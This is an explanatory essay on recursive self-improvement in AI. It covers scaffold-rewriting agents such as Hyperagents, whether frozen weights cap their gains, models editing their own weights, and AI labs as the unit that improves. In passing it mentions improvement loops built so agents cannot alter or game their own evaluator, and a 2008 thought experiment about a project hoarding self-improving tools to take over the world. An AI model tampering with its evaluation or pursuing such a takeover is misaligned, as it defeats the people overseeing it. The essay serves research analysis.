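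On coding, this made no clear difference. Over five runs on the 50 Polyglot search tasks, the median score rose from 0.140 to 0.340, compared with 0.380 for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. That is unsurprising, because practice at coding already helps an agent edit code. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with poetry, where learning to write better poems doesn't make an agent better at changing its own program.

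The main experiments therefore used two other tasks. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 iterations, and each run covered both tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes and the reward functions, GPT-4o judged the papers, and both models stayed frozen.

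These are median scores on the held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
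| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The version with a fixed meta agent, the same kind of control as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, did far worse than Hyperagents on both tasks, and the intervals don't overlap. The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine came much closer, and its difference from Hyperagents was not statistically significant on either task. So the editable meta agent did about as well as an improvement prompt that people had rewritten for these tasks, without needing that manual work.

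According to the logs, the meta agent in one run built a memory file and a tracker for scores across generations. It noted that generation 55 reviewed papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many, and that generation 66 accepted 94% of them and accuracy dropped to 52%. The next change added explicit grounds for rejection and made rejection the default in borderline cases. The model had no memory of earlier generations, so without the file it would have had to work out these problems again from the raw results.

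The gap on paper review is less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and that the score therefore doesn't measure how well the model can judge papers. A later agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent can score about 0.5 just by giving valid answers. Fixing the format could therefore account for most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710, leaving perhaps 0.2 for better judgement. The fixed meta agent apparently never solved the formatting problem, since even the top of its interval is far below what guessing would achieve.

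This is less of a problem for the robotics result, because the starting agent sometimes produced a working reward function. But an agent that failed the first stage of testing on either task got zeros for all the remaining tests on both, so a broken paper reviewer could also have held back progress in robotics.

### Moving the meta agent to a new task

Zhang and colleagues then measured the skill of improving directly. They take a meta agent *M* and a starting task agent *A*, and let *M* produce up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants. *M* itself stays fixed throughout. The score, improvement@k or imp@k, is the gain of the best new agent over the one that *M* started with:

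$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A' \in \{A^1, \dots, A^k\}} U(A') - U(A)$$

In practice, imp@50 is measured by choosing the one of 50 new agents that scores best on a separate validation set, then comparing it with *A* on the test set. If *A* scores 0.20 there and the chosen agent scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25. Because *M* can't change during the test, a high value shows that *M* was already good at improving agents when the test began.

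The researchers tested the agents on grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, a task that no meta agent had worked on. The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs reached 0.630, while agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0.0. The researchers chose which hyperagents to transfer by measuring how much each one's descendants had improved on its score, giving less weight to distant descendants. This resembles the clade measure, except that it subtracts the agent's own score.

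A transferred hyperagent brings its task agent along with its meta agent, so either could be responsible for the gain. The researchers separated them by undoing every code change to one part while keeping the changes to the other. The imp@50 values for all five runs were:

| Transferred part | Five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
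| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the meta agent itself improved. The runs in the first and third rows start from the same task agent, use the same frozen models and have the same number of iterations. Only the meta agent differs, and the worst run with the transferred meta agent beats the best run with the original by 0.42.

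It is less clear how general the new skill is. The starting agent scored 0.0 on mathematics grading, again because its output was in the wrong format. ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, scores 0.670 on the same test, so much of the 0.620 may be what the model can do once the scaffold lets it answer properly. Zhang and colleagues also started a run from ProofAutoGrader, which already gives valid answers, and added a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, the score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700. This improved a grader that already worked, but the gain is small for a test of 100 tasks, and they did no matching run with the original meta agent.

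The head start also faded. When the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with transferred experience reached 0.640 after 200 iterations, and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience from the earlier tasks seems to have saved time without producing a clearly better grader.

Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the loop couldn't change the evaluator, the tasks, the model or the way it chose parents. In a side experiment, they let it rewrite parent selection, starting from random choice. This gave an average test score of 0.491 over the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the handwritten formula, but none of the differences was significant. They counted iterations rather than computation, and an evolved meta agent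 may make more model calls per iteration than the original. The transfer result therefore comes close to effective recursion but doesn't quite meet its requirement of a comparable budget.

### How much a better meta agent adds

Other groups have since compared fixed and changing meta agents, and mostly found smaller differences. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Hyperagents on six games in *SelfImprove-Bench*. In a combat game, its score on new levels rose from 0.597 to 1.433. But when they classified the 345 changes the system kept across all six games, they found none to the meta agent. These gains are therefore not evidence of recursion, even though the system was allowed to change how it made improvements.

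Xu and colleagues then applied the same method to an existing scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly told the system that it could evolve the meta agent. This time, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the retained changes modified the meta agent. In the combat game, the best version raised the score from 0.751 to 1.326. A version with a fixed meta agent reached 1.207, about four fifths of that gain. Both scored below the 1.433 from the earlier run in which the system had not changed its meta agent.

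The pattern is similar in coding. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the meta agent fixed lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model, and in one line of descent the fixed version did slightly better. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, used a fixed meta agent by design and still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a benchmark of customer-service conversations by 17.8 points. The model behind the meta agent may not matter much either. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports that a small open model with 20 billion parameters found the same gains as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one coding setting, although a meta agent must at least be able to follow instructions and write working edits.

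Two other papers add evidence that skill at improving can transfer. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) gives Hyperagents a component that predicts how a change will turn out. After learning on paper review and robotics, the component raised median accuracy on mathematics grading by 8 points over plain Hyperagents. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), evolved instructions for improving agents helped on most new targets, but those evolved on a single benchmark lowered the average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

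The transfer experiment is evidence that the part that makes the improvements can get better while the model stays frozen, if the model and scaffold are counted as one system. Replacing only the meta agent made the same weights much better at producing working agents for an unfamiliar task. The benefit depends heavily on how poor the original meta agent was. The largest differences come from a meta agent that had a one-line prompt and had to repair a broken output format, and better starting points leave much less to gain. Progress in Hyperagents also levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the cause, but the frozen weights could also be.

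## Does a frozen model set a limit, and does changing the weights remove it?

Loops that rewrite a scaffold tend to run out of improvements after a while. The frozen weights are an obvious possible cause, since the same network has to write the code however good its tools become. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* formalizes this idea with a short piece of mathematics. The paper compares the agent to a craftsman whose workshop changes but whose hands don't. Sharper tools let him do more, but no change to the workshop makes his hands more dexterous.

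### The argument for a ceiling

Take an agent that revises one piece of code over and over. Let *V* be the quality of a draft on a scale from 0 to 1, *z*₀ the first draft, and η (eta) the average gain in each round. All the gains together have to fit into the room above the first draft:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0)$$

If the first draft scores 0.6 out of 1, the agent can gain at most 0.4. At 0.05 a round, it would reach the maximum in eight rounds. It can keep improving indefinitely only if its gains shrink towards zero.

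A score with a maximum has less room to rise as it nears that maximum, whatever is being improved. Suppose the online shop tests its coding tool on 100 bugs, and the lab behind the tool releases a new model every month. Once the tool has gone from fixing 60 bugs to fixing 90, it can gain only ten more, so the curve flattens even if each new model is a huge advance. The same would happen if the weights stayed frozen and only the scaffold improved. Levelling off near the top of a benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model, the agent or the lab has reached a limit, because the benchmark may have too few unsolved problems left to measure further improvement.

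Levelling off well below the maximum needs another explanation, and the paper attributes it to the set of changes the agent can reach. If no reachable draft scores above some level *B*, *B* replaces 1 in the formula and the gains run out sooner. Gains that never fall below a fixed minimum, however small, would eventually push the score past any *B*, so they require a set of reachable changes that keeps growing and a score with no maximum. A growing set isn't enough on its own, because each addition could bring a smaller gain than the last.

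The paper then splits the agent into its weights *W* and its scaffold *C*, and makes two assumptions:

- M1: rewriting the scaffold can add to the set of changes the agent can reach, while *W* stays the same.
- M2: for any given *W* there is a highest quality, *V\**(*W*), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

The paper's example of M1 is a hypothetical agent stuck on a test that passes and fails at random. The agent writes a script to isolate the test and saves the script for later rounds. It can then check patches it couldn't check before, although the model hasn't changed.

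Under both assumptions, the agent can never exceed *V\**(*W*), but its progress toward that limit can be uneven. Gains might fall from 0.05 a round to 0.01, jump to 0.06 when the agent builds a useful tool, and then fall again. To get past the limit, someone or something has to change the weights or the architecture.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. Without M1, a frozen model would mean a fixed set of changes, and the gains would dwindle. Without M2, better scaffolds might keep raising the limit forever. M2 is close to being the conclusion itself, since it is the assumption that the weights set a final limit. The researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to verify the algebra. They say that Lean can't verify the assumptions and that nobody has measured either one.

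M2 can also be true but uninformative. If scores cannot exceed 1, *V\**(*W*) = 1 is always a valid ceiling. M2 matters only if some model's ceiling is below the highest score the task allows. Showing this would require ruling out a score above that ceiling for every scaffold the model could build, including those no search has found.

M1 has more support. The Darwin Gödel Machine's large gain with a frozen model is roughly what one would expect under M1. But a success rate can also rise because a system solves the same tasks more reliably, without becoming able to solve new ones.

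Some evidence suggests that the weights affect how much a scaffold can add. The paper cites an experiment by Xue and Yang in which models designed their own improvement process. A strong model did better with its own process than with pipelines prescribed by people, while a medium one did worse. STOP showed a similar pattern, improving with GPT-4 and declining with GPT-3.5. These results fit a ceiling that depends on the model, but also the weaker claim that models that are worse at programming write worse scaffolds.

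### Levelling off in practice

The paper's main experiment gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet or on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds it received either nothing from the previous attempt, the previous patch alone, or the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. Five repeats of each combination of bug report, model and feedback made 1,650 runs.

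The score was the share of a task's tests that passed, and these are the average gains on the best score so far:

| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink, as the formula requires in the long run, but the researchers point out two other possible reasons. Solved tasks add zero to the 55-task average in every later round, and the tasks still open are the harder ones. The loop also stopped working on each task once it passed, so we don't know how further rounds would have gone on the full set. Four rounds are very few for judging a limit, and Haiku's gain hardly fell between the third and the fourth.

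A more basic problem for the paper's hypothesis is that the agent never rewrote its scaffold, so the experiment is not evidence for or against M1. It does show that how well a fixed scaffold performs can depend heavily on the model. Sonnet solved between 85% and 89% of the tasks and Haiku between 44% and 49%, counting a task as solved when at least 60% of its tests passed. Neither figure is a *V\**(*W*), the best result over all possible scaffolds, because the experiment tried only one.

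The second dataset covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session is a run of commits (saved batches of changes) less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed fell as the session went on. According to a fitted curve, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before.

The same shape appears in 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022, before the company's programmers used AI tools, with each commit changing about 86% as many lines as the last. People usually do the bulk of a job first and then polish it, so they change fewer lines towards the end because they have nearly finished. The same decline in an agent's sessions therefore need not mean that it has run out of reachable changes. Changed lines are also a poor measure of quality. Sessions with Claude Opus and with the weaker Sonnet kept the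 same share of the lines they touched, about 0.55, so this kind of measure doesn't pick up a difference between the models.

The researchers acknowledge that the paper's data can't show whether the model can reach only a fixed set of changes or whether editing just has the usual diminishing returns. They specify, but did not run, an experiment that could distinguish the two by holding the model fixed and varying only the scaffold.

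Running many copies of a frozen model does not raise the limit as the paper defines it. The paper proves that picking the best answer from several agents reaches exactly the ceiling of the best single agent, though sooner. But it defines an agent's ceiling as the highest quality the agent reaches on any task, so a group can still solve many more tasks than its best member, as long as something can recognise the right answers. Suppose one agent can solve only the first of two tasks and another can solve only the second. Each has a ceiling of 1 and an average score of 0.5. Picking the better answer each time raises the average to 1.0, while the ceiling stays at 1.

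A majority vote doesn't need anything to recognise correct answers, but it works only if the agents fail on different tasks. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* they mostly failed on the same ones. The researchers treated each combination of model, feedback and repeat as a separate agent, giving 30 in total. On 23 of the 55 tasks, at least half of the agents failed, and on at least one task all 30 did. Every agent used a model from the same company, so agents built on a wider range of models might do better.

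### A model that edits its own weights

If M2 is right, getting past *V\**(*W*) requires new weights, but they may not be enough. Changing the weights can lower the ceiling instead of raising it, and a loop that keeps changing them can also run out of changes that help.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system that comes unusually close to a model improving itself. Normally, a training algorithm computes the changes to a model's weights. In SelfWrite, the model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes a program that constructs the changes without a training step.

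Each generation begins with the current model answering 500 fresh mathematics problems four times each. The model then works in eight independent Python sessions. In each session, it can read those answers and inspect its own weights and activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the network runs, and it returns a program that builds a small edit to the weights. The system scores the eight candidate edits on 500 hidden "gate" problems. If any of them improve the score, it merges the one with the largest gain into the model. The edited model then writes the next round of edits.

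One kind of edit, which the prompt suggests to the model, compares a layer's average activations on problems the model got wrong with those on problems it got right. The difference gives a direction *d*, scaled to length 1. The program then changes one of the layer's weight matrices, here called *A*:

$$A' = A - \alpha\, d\, d^{\top} A$$

This removes part of the matrix's output along *d*. Setting α = 0.5 halves that component and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The idea is that *d* may carry something associated with mistakes.

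Over five generations, accuracy on the gate problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On 500 test problems not used in the loop, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of test problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.60% to 84.80%.

The test gain is the fairer measure, because choosing the best of eight candidates on the gate problems favours those that scored well there by chance. The gain is also small, since 1.45 points is only 29 more correct answers out of 2,000 (four answers to each of 500 problems), and Zhang and Li give no confidence interval. It is still interesting that a model can write any useful edit to its own weights this way, but the result is little evidence of how far the method could go.

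The gains in successive generations were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points on the gate problems. The third gain was only two more correct answers, and in the fifth generation no candidate beat the current model, so the model stayed the same. These figures don't show improvement speeding up, but the best edits may have come first, which could hide a real gain in editing skill.

Zhang and Li conclude that the editor improves together with the model it edits. The edited model is better at mathematics, but they didn't test whether it is better at writing edits. They could have tested this directly by having the original model and the fourth-generation model each write edits for the same weights on the same budget. Without that test, it is hard to tell what the new weights contributed, because later editors also receive the best earlier programs and a searchable record of every attempt. The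 original model might have done just as well with the same programs and record. The *Hyperagents* experiments used a fixed meta agent to control for this sort of question, and SelfWrite has no equivalent.

### Who writes the change and who receives it

In most other systems that change weights, the model at most chooses what to train on. One example is SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025). SEAL gives a model a passage of text and prompts it to list the implications. A fixed fine-tuning procedure trains the model on the passage and the implications, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop rewards the model for writing implications that led to better answers.

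There are two weight updates here, one inside the other:

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta_t, \text{SE}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{RL}(\theta_t, r, \text{SE})$$

SE is the "self-edit", the text that the model wrote for its own training. SFT is the fine-tuning step, *r* is the reward, and RL is the outer loop's reinforcement learning. SEAL uses the updated weights θ′ only for the test, then discards them. The outer loop makes the lasting change, updating θ so that the model writes better self-edits. In that respect, SEAL trains the ability to improve more directly than a system that only practises a task does.

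These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as the percentage of questions it answered correctly:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| With the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| With GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| With the model's own implications, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

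The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% suggests that the model got better at writing material it could learn from. But the outer loop also changes the model that does the learning, so some of the rise could come from that change.

The comparison with GPT-4.1 matters more for the question of what improves itself. When the model learned one passage at a time, implications written by GPT-4.1 worked almost as well as the trained model's own, so a model can learn from implications it didn't write. The gap was larger with 200 passages, where even the untrained model's own implications did slightly better than GPT-4.1's. Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher model could write the edits for a student model. Such a system might change weights just as effectively, but nobody would say that the student improved itself.

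When the researchers updated the model's weights on one passage after another without resetting them, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. The outer loop also brought diminishing returns after its second round.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or improves the scaffold. But both SEAL and the follow-up let the model choose only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure performs the update.

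SIA is explicitly a two-model system. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After each run, Claude examines a full record of what the agent did. It then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or trains a small adapter, a set of extra weights attached to the model, and it also picks the training algorithm. In all three experiments it worked on the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to the weights:

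| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, frozen weights | After weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast GPU program (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Restoring missing values in gene-expression data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

On the GPU task, the program's running time fell from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017 after the weight training. Of the three results, this one looks most like a limit that scaffold changes couldn't get past. But the comparison doesn't establish such a limit, because the weight training was added after the scaffold search, and no version spent the same extra computation on more scaffold search or trained the weights first.

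Hebbar and colleagues say that weight updates build intuition "that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their gene-expression result doesn't fit this claim well, because the improvement came from two lines of code that round the restored values to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Any programmer could put those lines in a scaffold. The scaffold search never found them, but that doesn't show that it couldn't have.

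For the legal task, the paper describes scoring each training attempt on the test cases, so 70.1% is not a clean measure of performance on unseen cases.

The legal task also complicates M2. The best scaffold with frozen weights was built around a text classifier, a conventional statistical model fitted to the training cases. The weights of gpt-oss-120b hadn't changed, but the scaffold now contained learned weights of its own. If an agent can write code that trains a classifier, it might one day write code that trains a better language model and pass its tasks to that model. *V\**(*W*) would have to include whatever the new model could do. There would still be a ceiling, but it could be so far above the frozen model's abilities that an observer would learn very little from knowing the weights were frozen.

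### An agent that trains a different model

Agents can already improve language model training on a small scale. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) gives a coding agent such as Claude or Codex a file containing a small language model and its training code. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better than before. A second file holds the evaluation, which the agent is told not to change.

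*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a drop from 2.02 hours to 1.80 for a model about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different and much less sophisticated model, so this wasn't quite an AI improving its own training. The agent didn't change over the two days, apart from the record of its experiments. In this set-up, improving the agent is still a human's job, done by editing a third file that contains its instructions. Karpathy suggests that people could keep refining these instructions to find the version that makes research go fastest.

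The four questions give quite different answers for these systems:

| System | What proposes the change? | What changes? | What judges it? | What carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfWrite | The current model | Its own weights | Accuracy on hidden problems | The edited weights, with earlier programs and their results |
| SEAL | The model in training | Its own weights | Questions with known answers | Weights trained to write better self-edits |
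| SIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The scaffold of another agent and an adapter for its model | A fixed test for each task | The new scaffold and adapter |
| autoresearch | A coding agent | The training code of a small model | Prediction of unseen text | The edited training code |

These loops are all designed so that they cannot alter their judge. SelfWrite and SEAL are the only ones in which the model that proposes a change also receives it. SIA changes both the weights θ and the scaffold Σ of the agent it works on, but does not change the improver. In that sense it is less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit their own code. Hebbar and colleagues leave a self-improving improver to future work. They propose training the part that chooses between scaffold and weight changes, which currently relies on a frozen model's judgement.

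SelfWrite and SEAL also have fixed outer procedures. SelfWrite's researchers chose the prompt, the editing tools, the size limits and the rule for merging. SEAL's researchers chose both training algorithms. *Recursive Self-Improvement* says that for self-training models in general, "the loop itself stays fixed" and researchers set the objective, the update rule and the tests.

The essay reserves "recursive" for systems that also raise the standard by which later rounds are judged, without learning to game it. That seems too strict in general. An independent test that stays the same is the simplest way to find out whether one generation produces better successors than another, and an agent could pass such a test without changing it. But the essay is right that a fixed test limits what anyone can observe, because once scores approach the maximum, gains in score have to shrink whether or not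 the weights are frozen.

The autoresearch loop would affect the agent's own weights only if someone used the better training code to build the next model that powers the agent. Karpathy expects this to happen, and wrote on X that "All LLM frontier labs will do this." Kahn reports that Karpathy imagines swarms of agents tuning small models, with the most promising ideas moving up to larger ones and people contributing at the edges, if at all. The agents that found the improvements would still have the same weights, while their successors would benefit because a lab had trained them with the new code.

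## Why do some say the AI lab is the thing that improves itself?

An agent that finds a faster way to train models doesn't improve until someone trains a new model and puts it inside the agent. Labs do this routinely. People who see the lab as the thing that improves itself think self-improvement is already happening there, even though no model in the process edits itself.

### From one model to the next

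Building a model takes a lot of fairly ordinary work. Engineers write the training code and keep the machines running, while researchers choose experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company hands a growing share of this work to its model, Claude. It reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude can also run experiments that someone else has specified, but it is much weaker at deciding which experiments are worth running.

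Models also help produce the material that trains their successors. Much of today's training uses "environments", simulated workplaces with a task and a way of scoring the result. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout. A specialist firm hires an expert to design the documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and labs buy thousands of such environments. Agents are now improving every part of this process, and could even interview the expert.

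The code, the experimental results and the environments all shape the next model. If that model is a better programmer and experimenter, the staff use it for the same work, and the model after it benefits. The old model's weights never change. To describe this, the pair notation needs a third element, *R*, for the rest of the lab, including its training code, data, procedures and people:

$$L_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t, R_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{Train}(L_t)$$

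The whole lab produced the new weights. The old model θ*ₜ* contributed but could not have produced them alone. If the lab trained the new model from scratch, the two models may have no weights in common. This leaves few candidates for a "self" that exists both before and after the improvement. The lab is the obvious one, because its codebase, data and staff carry over from one model to the next.

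Most of the improvements are small. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 200 look for new methods and 800 look for ways to make current methods more efficient, such as adjusting the architecture, cleaning up the data and improving the software that trains and runs models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that such work, done by people, lets a lab get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year. Automated researchers might multiply that yearly gain by ten if people have missed most of the opportunities, or raise it by only a fifth if people have already found most of them. Either way, there would be no single moment when AI began to improve itself.

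### AlphaEvolve and one percent of a training run

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*, illustrates one such gain. Two frozen models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and a database keeps promising ones as material for later proposals. The database resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but AlphaEvolve usually improves programs other than its own code.

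One of those programs was part of the software that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying huge matrices, which a program called a kernel does on Google's TPU chips. The kernel divides each multiplication into blocks because the chip's fast memory can't hold everything at once. If the blocks are the wrong size, the chip sits idle while data loads. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the sizes, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

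The score was the kernel's running time on real chips, which was hard to game. Google collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, used half for the search and kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided the work, not what it calculated, so a faster rule couldn't make the answers wrong.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means the kernel did 1.23 times as much work in the same time, its running time fell by 18.7%. A 1% overall saving then implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that.

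Cutting a training run from 100 days to 99 doesn't by itself make the model more capable. Someone other than Gemini or AlphaEvolve has to decide to use the saved day for more training or another experiment. The gain first appears in *R*, the rest of the lab, and reaches the next model only if the lab uses it well. At this stage the lab can already do more with the same staff and chips, but someone who looked only at the models would see no improvement.

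The search also replaced months of engineering with days of automated experiments. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training process. That is fair if "Gemini" refers to a series of models, but the particular Gemini models that found the rule had finished training and did not benefit from it. Novikov and colleagues call the gains from the loop as a whole moderate and say they take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

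Another of AlphaEvolve's results makes the lab's boundary harder to draw. The system found a better way to assign jobs to machines across Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. This internal efficiency gain counts as self-improvement if the unit is Google. But if the unit is Google DeepMind, any extra computing power it receives as a result is an outside input, which a fair comparison would have to hold fixed.

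### Does the loop have to run without people?

Burtsev makes the most direct case for counting the wider system as what improves itself. He treats recursive self-improvement as "a property of an AI–R&D system", which may include human researchers, and he distinguishes the AI's autonomy from how much of its work reaches the next model. A lab where people check everything can pass on most of its gains if they check efficiently, while a highly autonomous system can lose most of its gains. On this view, removing people could even weaken self-improvement.

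In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark instead reserve "recursive self-improvement" for the fully autonomous case, and write that "We are not there yet". They treat the present situation, in which AI does much of the work while people set directions and judge results, as a separate path. If it continues, they expect labs' efficiency gains to compound. By their definition, a lab could speed up greatly without any recursive self-improvement.

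Clark has been less strict elsewhere. In a June 2026 interview on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots*, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he returned to the "prosaic" and "maximalist" versions of recursive self-improvement from his newsletter. In the first, organisations see a "compounding return from their AI systems", which he said was clearly happening. In the second, an AI system builds itself autonomously, which he said had not happened. He therefore counted the first as a form of recursive self-improvement, although the essay treats it as falling short.

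Other writers switch between the two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) first explains recursive self-improvement as AI speeding up AI research, then quotes Clark's prediction of a system that could carry out the instruction "Make a better version of yourself." Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, defines the term as autonomous, runaway acceleration and also says its early-to-middle stages are under way, at a time when people still run the labs. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as reporting "early signs" of recursive self-improvement "in today's systems", which could mean models, agents or the company's whole research process.

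In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimated a 60% or greater chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Even then, one model would build another rather than edit itself. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes him as saying that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". The thing that improves would still be the lab, now fully automated, with its line of models and the code, data and chips that they inherit.

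Another reason to look at the whole organisation is that it can get better or worse at using what its models produce. On *Odd Lots*, Clark described how Anthropic's engineers began to push about eight times as much code through the system that checks and merges changes, and broke it. People had to repair the system before they could benefit from the extra code. Anthropic's essay reports that human code review also became a bottleneck, and suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing bottlenecks over time. If so, a lab has something like the editable meta agent in Hyperagents, a part that gets better at making improvements, though in the lab that part consists largely of managers and engineers.

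Favaro and Clark also argue that gains would go on compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people would spend most of their time on that and leave the rest to Claude. But automating the rest would not be enough to keep gains compounding. Suppose that choosing directions makes up 5% of the work and only people can do it. If AI did the other 95% instantly, the lab would work 20 times as fast, but that gain would happen only once. For the gains to continue, each new model would also have to shrink the human 5%, make people faster at it, or produce better results from the same directions, which may well happen.

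### A dispute from 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much the same thing on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump, in which a single AI project became good enough at improving its own intelligence to far surpass everyone else. Hanson thought progress would be spread more widely. He argued that innovations usually build up across many firms that trade with and copy one another, so it would be very hard for a single project to outgrow the rest of the economy.

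Hanson described a thought experiment that now looks like a description of an AI lab. He imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. It would keep its best tools to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerge only when it was ready to take over the world. Hanson thought an investor should not believe this business plan, because tools have always helped to improve other tools, and no company had got far ahead of the rest of the world economy by keeping them private.

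His example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer behind the mouse, who had hoped from the 1960s that a team could use better computer tools to build still better ones. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough, because the tools improved but the brains using them, which did most of the important thinking, didn't. An AI that improved its own thinking would not have that fixed part.

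Today's labs fit neither picture very well. The loop runs through companies that have thousands of employees and depend on chips, data and electricity from elsewhere. That is closer to Hanson's economy than to a program rewriting itself. But only a few firms run the loop at the frontier, and they keep much of what they learn private, as UberTool would have done. Yudkowsky's reply to the Engelbart example also applies to the people who choose the lab's directions, because their brains don't improve each year as the models that write the code do.

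If innovations leak as easily as Hanson expected, even the lab may be too small to count as the thing that improves itself. Staff change employers, papers circulate and competitors copy successful methods. Burtsev argues that gains passed between organisations could become self-amplifying across the whole field, even if no single lab achieves this alone. In that case, it would be wrong to credit one lab with improving itself, for much the same reason that it would be wrong to credit one model.

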